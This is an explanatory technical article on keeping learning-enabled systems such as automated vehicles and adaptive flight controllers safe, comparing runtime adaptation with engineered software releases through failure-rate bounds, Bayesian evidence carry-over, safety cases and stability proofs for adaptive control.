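# Runtime adaptation and lifecycle engineering as ways to keep learning-enabled systems safe

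## What can change in a learning-enabled system after deployment

A learning-enabled system is a machine or device in which at least one function is learned from data by machine learning rather than programmed by hand. Automated vehicles are a familiar example, and others include some medical devices, robots and aircraft functions. Developers train and test the learned parts before deployment, but in service these parts encounter weather, objects and behaviour that were not in the training examples.

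Engineers deal with that gap in two ways. Under runtime adaptation, also known as online learning, the deployed system changes its own parameters or behaviour while it operates, without an engineer checking the result first. Under lifecycle engineering, engineers collect data from the field, change the system, verify the change and release it as a new version. Between releases, the learned component is a fixed model (also called "frozen" or "locked"), whose parameters stay as they were at approval. According to *Static vs. Dynamic*, on the aviation blog flyingforaliving, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the first kind of system "learning AI" and the second "learned AI".

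Until a fixed model is updated, on-board fault mitigation detects faults or unfamiliar situations and limits their consequences, using responses that engineers designed beforehand. One such response is a fallback, a simpler and better-verified controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the main function becomes unreliable. Systems in service also send their developer field feedback, which is data on faults, near misses and unfamiliar situations.

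### The running example

Suppose an automated vehicle is driving at 50 km/h when the road surface changes within a few seconds from dry asphalt to packed snow. Its shortest stopping distance is roughly d = v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip the road. The vehicle needs about 12 metres if μ is 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, and about 49 metres if μ is 0.2, a plausible value for packed snow. To stop within 12 metres on the snow, it would have to slow to 25 km/h before it next needs to stop.

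On another day, the same vehicle has good grip on a dry road but comes up behind a type of vehicle absent from its training data. The perception software may misclassify the unfamiliar vehicle or miss part of it, and the prediction software, which forecasts where other road users will go, then uses an incorrect description.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has dealt with versions of both. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), a company blog post, describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and that adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The post gives no figures for how quickly or reliably the software does this. Waymo encountered something close to the unfamiliar vehicle in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. One of its vehicles struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards across two lanes, and a few minutes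 later another Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup, as Newsday reported. Waymo (2024) traced the error to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the pickup and the tow truck, which led the software to mispredict the pickup's motion. Pickups and tow trucks are common, so it was probably the combination that was unfamiliar.

### Acceptable risk and the argument for it

Nobody can promise that a learning-enabled vehicle will never hurt anyone. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. That level differs from one use to another, and engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on it.

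Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an acceptable risk for a lorry on a freeway. The figure is an illustration from a lecture, not a regulator's limit. One vehicle running continuously would take about 11,400 years to reach 10⁸ hours. A fleet of 3,000 would take almost four years, with one death expected in that time at the acceptable rate. Waiting for deaths is therefore too slow a way to find out whether last week's software change made the fleet more dangerous.

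Learned components alone fall far short of the reliability that safety-critical systems typically require. The National Academies compared the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a vehicle sees many images of the same object and one misread frame rarely causes a crash. The committee concluded that the rest of the system has to supply the reliability the learned component lacks, for instance through extra sensors and fault detection, and that conclusion holds despite the difference between the two measures.

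Developers argue for a system's safety within stated limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed and approved to operate, such as freeways by day in good weather. The system or its operator has to keep it within the ODD. A Waymo spokesman, discussing plans for colder cities, told Smart Cities Dive that the company would pause operations when the weather fell outside the scope of its technology. If the pause depends on a learned component that recognises fog or snow, that component's errors affect the decision, as the National Academies point out.

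Inside the ODD, verification means checking whether the system meets its requirements, and validation means checking whether those requirements fit the system's real use. A braking controller may pass verification against a requirement written for wet asphalt but fail validation in a city where roads freeze. The developer assembles the results in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument is about a particular system in a particular state, so what may change afterwards matters a good deal.

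### Six kinds of change

The command that reaches the brakes and steering can be written as

u = f(x, m; c, k, w)

where x is the current estimate of the vehicle's state and surroundings, m is stored memory, c stands for calibration parameters, k for controller gains and w for network weights. A new software version can replace any of these, and f as well. The table ranks the changes by how much of the system's behaviour each can alter. The speeds are rough orders of magnitude and vary between designs.

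| What changes | Who makes the change | How fast | Check before it affects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the current state | On-board software | Milliseconds to seconds | None for the single value; engineers test the response to a range of values before release |
| Calibration parameter | On-board software, or engineers | Seconds to minutes on board | Usually none for the single update; engineers can fix limits beforehand |
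| Controller gains | An adaptive controller on board, or engineers | Seconds on board | Usually none for the single update; engineers can fix limits or prove stability beforehand |
| Stored memory or context | On-board software, a fleet server, or staff | Seconds on board, minutes across a fleet | Sometimes: staff can review an entry before the fleet receives it |
| Network weights | A learning algorithm on board, or engineers | Under a second per step on board; days to months by retraining | None on board, unless a separate monitor screens the outputs; tests before release when engineers retrain |
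| Whole software version | The developer's engineers | Days to months | Yes, by the developer, and for some changes by a regulator |

Updating a state estimate is ordinary feedback, which even a system with a fixed model uses all the time. In the running example, the vehicle revises μ from 0.8 to 0.2, and a speed rule unchanged since release returns a lower speed. Engineers can test that rule over the whole range of μ before deployment, but they cannot know in advance whether the estimate will be right on a given street.

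A system can adapt at runtime by adjusting its calibration parameters, which correct how confident a learned component is. Suppose the prediction software marks out regions that should contain another car's future position 99 percent of the time. On snow, other cars slide, and their positions fall outside the regions more than 1 percent of the time. A calibration step can widen the regions without changing the network. For a yes-or-no prediction with raw score s, Platt scaling computes the corrected probability as 1/(1 + e^−(as+b)), so only a and b need tuning. The National Academies note that such a small correction needs very little data and that a vehicle could tune it online, because it can observe the true paths of cars and pedestrians within a few seconds of predicting them.

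A controller gain is a multiplier that turns an error, such as too much wheel slip, into a correction, such as less brake pressure. A gain that suits asphalt can make the wheels alternately lock and release on ice. Changing a gain alters the response to every later error, and a bad value can make a stable controller unstable.

A system's memory can also change after deployment, which is easy to overlook. Waymo says its vehicles gather data on road conditions and share it with the rest of the fleet in the city, but it does not say whether a person reviews the data first. A shared report of ice changes how the other vehicles drive without changing any model weights. Some networks also take stored examples or instructions as part of their input, so changing these can change the system's behaviour even when the model is fixed.

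Engineers cannot check a change to a network's weights by reading them, because there may be millions or billions of weights and no single one has a readable meaning. An update that improves a vehicle's response to snow may also alter its response to a cyclist. Engineers who retrain the network can compare the old and new versions on the same test cases before deploying it, whereas learning on board exposes people in and around the vehicle to the new weights immediately.

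After the Phoenix collisions, Waymo's engineers developed, tested and validated a new software version to fix the problem. They began deploying it on December 20, 2023, nine days after the collisions. According to Future Transport News' *Waymo voluntarily recalls outdated software*, the whole fleet had it by January 12, 2024. In some fields, a regulator can approve a predetermined change control plan, which specifies in advance which later changes a developer may make and how it must test each one.

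The ranking is by reach, and a change with little reach can still be dangerous. A wrong friction estimate can kill someone even if the vehicle's learned weights never change. The ranking does explain why the two events in the running example need different remedies. Grip can be described by one or two numbers measured continuously at the wheels, whereas an unfamiliar vehicle may require new categories, labelled images and a changed planner.

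### Distribution shift and open environments

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. One of the three causes that the National Academies name is poor coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). A classifier trained on clear photographs of stop signs has difficulty with signs in harsh conditions, and a robot's success at grasping drops sharply when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. A vehicle has the same weakness if its developer approved it for winter but recorded few icy streets.

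Training in simulation can also leave a model unprepared for real conditions. Developers simulate dangerous scenes because they are rare and hard to record. Waymo, for example, simulates a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. But simulated ice may differ from real ice in ways that affect tyre grip or lidar readings, and a model can learn the simulated version.

The last cause, rare cases becoming common, is less obvious because the model may do exactly as well on each kind of case as it did in testing. Training tends to achieve a low average error by accepting more errors on rare cases. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1 percent on dry roads and 20 percent on snow, and 1 percent of drives are on snow. Its average error rate is then about 1.2 percent. In a winter when half the drives are on snow, the average rises to 10.5 percent, even though the model has not changed. The committee's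 own example is a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then deploy among veterans or rural patients. Dietterich explains that statistical guarantees hold for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on a region the training data covers poorly.

Better data can reduce all of these within a known domain, but it cannot cover what does not exist yet. The National Academies contrast closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, with open worlds, where new obstacles, road conditions and vehicles can appear. Public roads are open worlds, and restricting the operational design domain (ODD) does not change that, because even a system limited to dry freeways in daylight can meet a new kind of vehicle.

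The committee derives two requirements from this. First, the system must detect the novelty and respond safely at once, so it needs a novelty detector, a component that flags inputs unlike the training data. If the software cannot identify an object at 100 metres, the National Academies suggest that the vehicle slow down while the sensors gather more information, and leave a wide margin if the object looks capable of moving. But a vehicle that does only this will be slow and awkward around every example of the new type for as long as it is in service. The second requirement is therefore an "outer loop", a process that collects training and verification data for the new type, retrains perception to recognise it, and modifies path planning so that the vehicle behaves properly around it.

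The committee says that systems must "adapt continually". Most of the steps it lists are work for a development organisation, and they include using separate data for verification. Its finding therefore supports lifecycle engineering more directly than runtime adaptation, although it does not rule out faster adaptation at runtime within the slower engineering cycle.

### The case for each approach, and the mixtures

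The case for runtime adaptation is that developers cannot foresee every condition a system will meet, and some conditions require a quick response. A vehicle on ice, for example, cannot wait days for an update. *Online Active Learning Architecture for Safety-Critical Control Systems* (2026) objects that a model with fixed parameters has to interpret new states through assumptions formed before deployment. It proposes local learning rules with damping, so that a controller can keep learning and stay stable. Robots also cannot count on a connection to their developers, and *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) criticizes earlier runtime-learning systems for relying on communication with the cloud. It also accepts that even a slight safety violation can be catastrophic for many robots. The designs it builds on run a high-assurance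 module alongside the learning module to compensate for the learning module's faults.

Lifecycle engineering allows someone to review a change before it reaches the public. The developer knows which version each vehicle runs, can reproduce a failure, and can apply what it learns from one vehicle's failure to all of them. The weakness is delay, as the second Phoenix collision shows. It involved the same pickup and the same error as the first, only minutes later. A release may also fail to fix the problem. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US road-safety regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether a Waymo update of late 2025 had failed to stop its vehicles from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

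Few designers choose one approach for everything. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of large models that run on robots and similar machines, finds that researchers use bounded corrections in operation, such as compensating for sensor drift or adapting a small set of parameters, rather than unrestricted relearning of the full model. They combine these corrections with safety filters and monitors. The survey attributes the success of these methods to the narrow limits on what they may change. The National Academies committee says that a single model robust enough for every condition may be so conservative that it performs poorly, like a vehicle that always drives as if on ice. It calls for research that combines robustness with real-time adaptation, for instance by switching between several models.

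The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) covers devices with machine learning in general but warns that autonomous or adaptive models may need additional considerations.

Dietterich asks which repairs an AI system could safely apply to itself and gives two modest examples. The system might add a new hazard region to its path planner, and it might prepare the training data for an update of its perception and controllers. In Phoenix, a new hazard region could in principle have reached the second vehicle within the few minutes available, but that was too little time to retrain and test a prediction model.

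## What a software change does to the safety evidence

Part of the evidence in an automated vehicle's safety case is its driving record, meaning the hours it has covered without serious harm. Those hours count for the software version that drove them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why with a simple model. Software does not wear out, so its faults are there from the start. The environment supplies a random sequence of inputs, and the system fails when one of them triggers a fault. For a learned classifier, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the probability of a wrong answer as

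G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

where N(x) is the network's answer to input x and f(x) is the right answer. The bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability of meeting x in use. Retraining changes N, and with it the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. A snowy winter changes O. After either change, the old hours describe a combination of software and conditions that no longer exists.

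Engineers of physical structures can often argue from continuity. A beam that held ten tonnes will hold nine, and a slightly thicker beam will hold at least as much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails under particular combinations of events, and a small edit can add a new combination that makes it fail.

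### The 3/n bound

Suppose a version fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, where a failure is a death that the vehicle causes. The probability of driving n hours without one is e^(−λn). If λ is high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would give a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

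λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, then, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Dietterich's illustrative target is 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Supporting it at 95 percent confidence takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a death. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, covers 3 × 10⁷ hours a year, so it would need ten years on one unchanged software version. A single death in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, or nearly 16 years.

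The test is also hard to pass. A fleet whose true death rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour would average three deaths in 3 × 10⁸ hours and have only a 5 percent chance of none. A fleet ten times safer than the target would still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one death.

The bound assumes that future use resembles the recorded hours. Suppose 1 percent of the fleet's driving is on snow. A clean year then gives 3 × 10⁷ hours overall but only 3 × 10⁵ on snow, so the bound for snow is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. If conditions shift, a fixed model's record may therefore no longer support its safety claim, even though the software hasn't changed.

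### The limits of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement typical of life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. This implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

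Butler and Finelli extrapolated how much a program improves as developers fix the faults they find. They used data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. At ten inputs a second, the required failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

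Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals the faults that often cause failures early, and the faults that remain rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

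Redundancy does not avoid the problem, because confirming that redundant programs rarely enough fail together requires the original testing times. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two or more should fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone who attempts the problem.

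Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running another t hours without failure. A fleet that has gone one year without failure therefore has an even chance of going a second, if it drives the same number of hours. By the same formula, an observer who wants an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours must first see that many.

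*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to road vehicles, using a less demanding benchmark, the US human-driven rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the paper's assumed test-driving speed of 25 miles per hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 27 times the rate in Dietterich's illustration. Showing that a vehicle is no worse than the benchmark takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016), calculated that 10,000 vehicles could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. A large operator could therefore show that its vehicles meet the human benchmark within the life of one release, but it would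 have to deploy them before it had that evidence.

Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the equipment that generates the tests and on the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. They also object to being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can collect.

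Regulators have approved critical software anyway. The avionics guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures. It relied on good development practice instead. British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms must provide any further protection needed. Both policies rely less on test hours, but analyses and reviews, like tests, apply to a particular version of the software.

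### What happens at each update

The following table applies the 3/n bound to the same 10,000 vehicles under different policies, on the generous assumption that nobody dies. For each software version, it counts only the hours driven by that version.

| How the software changes | Hours on one version | 95% upper limit, deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One version for ten years | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| One version for a year | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
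| A new version every month | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Each vehicle learns its own parameters, then keeps them for a year | 3,000 | 10⁻³ |
| Each vehicle changes its own parameters daily | About 8 | About 0.4 |

A limit of 10⁻³ per hour means that the vehicle's own record cannot rule out a rate that high, though the true rate may be lower. Butler and Finelli anticipated the case in the last row, noting that if the failure rate changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant rate.

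Each release in lifecycle engineering also resets the driving record. With monthly releases, each version starts with no driving hours and never accumulates enough to demonstrate a failure rate within a factor of 100 of the 10⁻⁸ target. The fleet pools its hours between updates, which is a large advantage over vehicles that each learn separately. But a developer that releases often cannot claim a low failure rate from the current version's driving record alone.

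### How much evidence carries over

A one-line correction probably should not erase ten years of good driving, and Bayesian statistics lets an assessor count some of the old record. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is, and revises it as hours accumulate. However, supporting a claim of a very low failure rate requires a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours after only 10³ hours of testing must have believed roughly that figure before testing began.

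Conservative Bayesian inference limits the influence of wishful thinking. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Let C be the assessor's confidence that the old version met the target, and φ the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Whatever the connection between those two beliefs, the confidence that the new version meets the target is at least

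θ = C + φ − 1

If C and φ are both 0.95, θ is 0.90. (An assessor who began with all rates equally plausible would reach the same 95 percent for the 3/n bound, although the bound is not strictly a statement of belief.) The calculation requires φ to be the assessor's belief after seeing the old version's record. This matters because a long clean record suggests that the old version was very good, which makes it harder for a successor to be no worse.

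Now suppose that the new version drives n hours without a death. Let ε be the target rate and p a higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts the confidence θ exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above p. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

With θ = 0.90, ε = 10⁻⁸ and p = 10⁻⁷, the fleet reaches 95 percent confidence after about 8.3 million hours, or roughly 100 days. Without the old record, it would need a year. If the assessor is less sure of the change and θ is only 0.5, the fleet needs slightly more than a year even with the old record.

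Confidence in the original target of 10⁻⁸, by contrast, stays at 90 percent however long the new version drives. This is because the least favourable prior puts the remaining doubt at rates barely above the target, and failure-free driving provides almost no evidence to distinguish those rates from the target. The losses also add up. If each update lowers confidence by five percentage points and the assessor gains none in between, ten updates reduce the guaranteed confidence from 95 percent to 45 percent. With φ = 0.999, it would still be 94 percent after ten updates.

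A great deal therefore depends on φ, which a developer could try to justify from its past updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its history. After n successes in n attempts, and with no prior opinion, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to updates, 18 successes in a row would justify 0.95, but 0.999 would take 998. The developer would also have to know that each update had succeeded, and the updates would have to be alike. Expert judgement calls for caution too. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that intensive and expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong". Fixes can also introduce faults, and for some large systems Littlewood and Strigini report a stage at which another fix was as likely to harm reliability as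 to improve it.

A small, carefully verified conventional program may have no dangerous faults at all, so an assessor can set ε to zero. With θ = 0.90, the fleet could then support the 10⁻⁸ target at 95 percent confidence in about two and a half years instead of ten. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this applies to machine learning, because failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model seems unlikely in any real application. It may still apply to a simple fallback that surrounds the model, if the update does not change the fallback.

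### Verifying the rule of adaptation

Supporters of runtime adaptation can reply that engineers need not approve each set of parameters if they can verify the rule that produces them, and so every state that the rule can reach. In *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) separate the requirements on the running system from those on the adaptation process, such as stability and settling time, a distinction this reply needs. They add that the system's required properties must hold before, during and after an adaptation.

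A toy version of the vehicle's anti-lock brakes shows how such an argument works. Let s be the error in wheel slip, k the controller gain and b the strength with which the brakes affect slip on the current surface. Suppose that one control step turns the error into

s′ = (1 − kb)s

and that b lies between 0.5 on the most slippery road and 2 on the grippiest. If the software keeps k between 0.1 and 0.9, then kb stays between 0.05 and 1.8, and the size of the factor 1 − kb never exceeds 0.95. The error therefore shrinks by at least 5 percent at every step, whichever gain the learning rule picks and however often it changes its mind. One proof covers the whole range, and no vehicle has to build up a driving record for its own value of k.

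The result depends on the system having a single error variable. With several, the system can be stable at each fixed gain but unstable when it switches rapidly between gains, which is why the word "during" matters in Cheng and colleagues' requirement. The proof also depends on b staying in its range. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real road may differ from that description.

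Network weights are much harder to treat this way. Bensalem and colleagues report that formal methods for checking a network's robustness are limited in either network size or the number of input dimensions that may vary. These methods check one fixed set of weights, whereas the reply requires a result for every set that learning could produce. Many of the relevant properties, such as "recognises any vehicle under tow", also have no formal specification. Engineers can instead verify a limit on what the network's outputs may do, which leaves the weights free to change within that limit.

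The reply also has a statistical form, which treats the learning rule as the product and pools the hours of all the vehicles that use it. If 10,000 self-adjusting vehicles drive for a year without a death, the 95 percent upper limit on their average death rate that year is 10⁻⁷ per hour. This inference is valid, but only for the average. A vehicle whose learning had led to a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would still have had a 74 percent chance of a year without a death. The limit also applies to the next year only if the vehicles then encounter similar conditions and the rule leads them to similar states.

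### Checking before exposure

Both approaches therefore put versions on the road with little or no driving record of their own. In practice, they differ in whether anyone checks the new version before people are exposed to it.

Comparison tests on a retrained network can expose a serious regression, although they fall far short of demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the simulation is faithful, 30,000 simulated hours without a failure put an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour on the failure rate, and nobody has to be in the vehicle. The same tests are a source of φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The developer can then release the new version in stages, so that few people ride with it during its first hours of use.

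A vehicle that changes its own weights skips this step, though an automatic on-board test, such as one using a stored set of difficult scenes, would partly make up for it. Such a test can cover only the scenes and pass criteria that engineers chose earlier, and no engineer sees the result before the vehicle acts on it. Verifying a range for the parameters, as in the braking example, is better because it covers every possible change in advance. Where such a proof is available, there is much less reason to insist on a separate release.

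### Safety cases updated in operation

A system that changes often needs frequent updates to its safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, and that this is expensive and error-prone. Engineers also tend to overestimate what a change affects, so they repeat work that was still valid.

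Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a safety case that software can partly maintain. The case is a tree in which evidence supports claims and claims support larger claims. Each claim has labels that list its evidence, any assumption that needs monitoring in operation, and the likely cost of replacing the evidence. On-board monitors check the assumptions and track a confidence score for the claim. If an assumption fails, or if the score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as open again. When engineers change the system, they use the labels to help sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew evidence only for the invalid and uncertain ones.

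The paper describes all of this but builds only the part that operates before deployment. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. The researchers verified models of the robot's behaviour with two formal tools. When the properties or results from one tool change, their plug-in rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers link the other tool's results by hand. The robot is an illustrative scenario, and its safety controller has three predefined modes instead of learned behaviour. The demonstration therefore supports only the claim that software can keep part of an argument consistent with its formal evidence. It does not test whether monitors would reopen the right claims on a real machine, or whether confidence scores would be meaningful for a newly retrained network.

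Better tracking of safety evidence cannot shorten the tests that produce it. If an update invalidates a claim based on 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving, software can flag the claim as needing new evidence within seconds, but collecting the replacement hours still takes ten years.

A well-organised safety argument could reduce how much evidence an update invalidates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each learned component a contract that states the conditions it assumes and the properties its outputs should have. A perception network's contract might specify the weather it can handle and the largest error in its position estimates. If a retrained network meets the same contract, the evidence about the planner can in principle remain valid, and engineers have to re-examine only the network. Under this proposal,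 engineers would version the contracts together with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation.

The proposal is a research agenda, and its open problems include the combination of evidence and certification over the life cycle. The Phoenix collisions illustrate one difficulty. A contract that limited errors in position and speed might not have covered a pickup facing the wrong way behind a tow truck, and a new network could meet every term and still mispredict where the pickup would go.

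## Adaptive controllers that retune themselves in operation

Engineers were trying to verify rules of adaptation long before vehicles used large neural networks. In the early 1950s, according to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, a control theorist at the University of Illinois, designers needed autopilots that worked over a wide range of altitudes and speeds, and one set of fixed gains was not enough. One answer was gain scheduling, in which engineers work out gains for many flight conditions beforehand and the autopilot looks up the right ones. The other was a controller that adjusts its own gains from the errors it measures, which might also cope with damage the engineers hadn't planned for.

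Controllers of the second kind are a favourable case for runtime adaptation because they are small enough for a mathematical proof of stability and test pilots have flown them on full-size aircraft.

### Model reference adaptive control

In model reference adaptive control, engineers first write a reference model, which describes how they want the aircraft to respond. The controller compares the aircraft's actual response with the model's and changes its own gains until the two agree. NASA flew controllers of this kind on an F/A-18 fighter. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, gives the controllers' roll equations, which are simple enough to follow by hand.

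Let r be the roll rate that the pilot commands, in degrees per second, and pₘ the roll rate of the reference model:

dpₘ/dt = −aₘpₘ + br

With aₘ = b = 2, the model settles at the commanded rate and covers about 63 percent of the change in half a second. The real aircraft's roll rate p follows

dp/dt = −(aₘ + bθ)p + bu

where u is the command to the control surfaces. The unknown number θ describes how far the aircraft's damping, its natural resistance to rolling, has moved from the design value. The control law is

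u = r + θ̂p

where θ̂ is the controller's estimate of θ. Substituting it gives dp/dt = −aₘp + br + b(θ̂ − θ)p. When θ̂ equals θ, the last term vanishes and the damaged aircraft responds like the reference model.

The controller has no way to measure θ directly. It uses the tracking error e = pₘ − p and changes its estimate by the rule

dθ̂/dt = γep

where γ is the learning rate. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than it should, p is positive and e is negative, so θ̂ falls and the feedback opposes the roll more strongly.

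The proof that this works uses a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which is to find a quantity resembling energy that can never increase. Here it is

V = ½e² + (b/2γ)(θ̂ − θ)²

The tracking error obeys de/dt = −aₘe − b(θ̂ − θ)p. When we differentiate V, the first half therefore contributes −b(θ̂ − θ)ep, and the update rule contributes the same term with the opposite sign. They cancel, leaving

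dV/dt = −aₘe²

V never rises, so the tracking error e and the gain stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the sum of e² over all time is finite. Because e's rate of change is also bounded, e must shrink to zero by Barbalat's lemma. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a course by a Boeing engineer, covers this lemma together with Lyapunov's method.

One of the failures in the F/A-18 flights was a simulated 117 percent loss of roll damping, which makes a roll build up instead of dying away. In the example, this failure makes θ jump from 0 to −1.17. Suppose the aircraft is rolling steadily at the commanded 10 degrees per second when this happens, and γ is 0.01. If θ̂ stays at zero, the roll rate reaches 38 degrees per second after one second and keeps growing. With adaptation, the roll rate peaks at about 20 degrees per second after 0.6 seconds, dips to about 8, and is within 0.2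 of the commanded rate after five seconds, when θ̂ is close to −1.17.

The proof also guarantees in advance that the tracking error will never exceed 16.5 degrees per second, because V starts at 137. A controller with θ̂ fixed at −1.17 would also survive the damage, but it would give an undamaged aircraft less than half the roll rate its pilot asked for.

### What the proof requires

The argument takes only a few lines because it leaves a great deal out. It depends on these assumptions:

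- The damage has a form that the control law can cancel. The reference model must have the same order as the aircraft, and the effect of the controls, b, must be known. (More elaborate versions need only its sign.)
- θ is constant, or changes slowly compared with the aircraft's motion.
- The sensors report p exactly, and no gust or other outside disturbance acts on the aircraft.
- The control surfaces deliver u in full and without delay.
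- The equation leaves out no fast dynamics, such as the bending of the airframe.

The proof also does not guarantee that θ̂ will reach θ. In straight flight p is zero and every value of θ̂ produces the same zero error, so a wrong gain can go undetected until the next manoeuvre. The controller identifies the right gain only if the aircraft moves enough, a condition engineers call persistent excitation.

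Aircraft control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) used simulations of an unstable hypersonic vehicle to test how these limits affect adaptive control. With the limits in place, the standard adaptive controller gave an unacceptable response, while a version whose update rule accounted for them followed its commands.

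### Drift and unmodelled dynamics

Sensor noise alone can push the gain in one direction. Suppose the sensor adds noise n that is too fast for the aircraft to respond to. The update rule then multiplies e − n by p + n. The noise averages to zero, but the product contains −n², which does not. If the noise has a typical size of 1 degree per second and γ is 0.01, θ̂ falls by about 0.01 per second, or 36 in an hour. During a roll, the tracking error caused by a wrong gain would push θ̂ back, but nothing corrects it in level flight.

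In the simple equation this drift looks harmless, because more feedback only damps the roll faster. In 1985, Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample that became a standard one in the field. Their plant followed dy/dt = −y + 2u, except that a fast, well-damped second stage, absent from the designer's model, came between the controller and the output. With feedback u = −ky, the stability of the complete system depends on the roots of

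s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k

The system is stable only while 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259, which requires k to be below about 17. The designer's model, however, is stable for every positive k. If k started at zero and drifted up by 0.01 per second, it would reach the limit in about 28 minutes, and the system would begin to oscillate two or three times a second.

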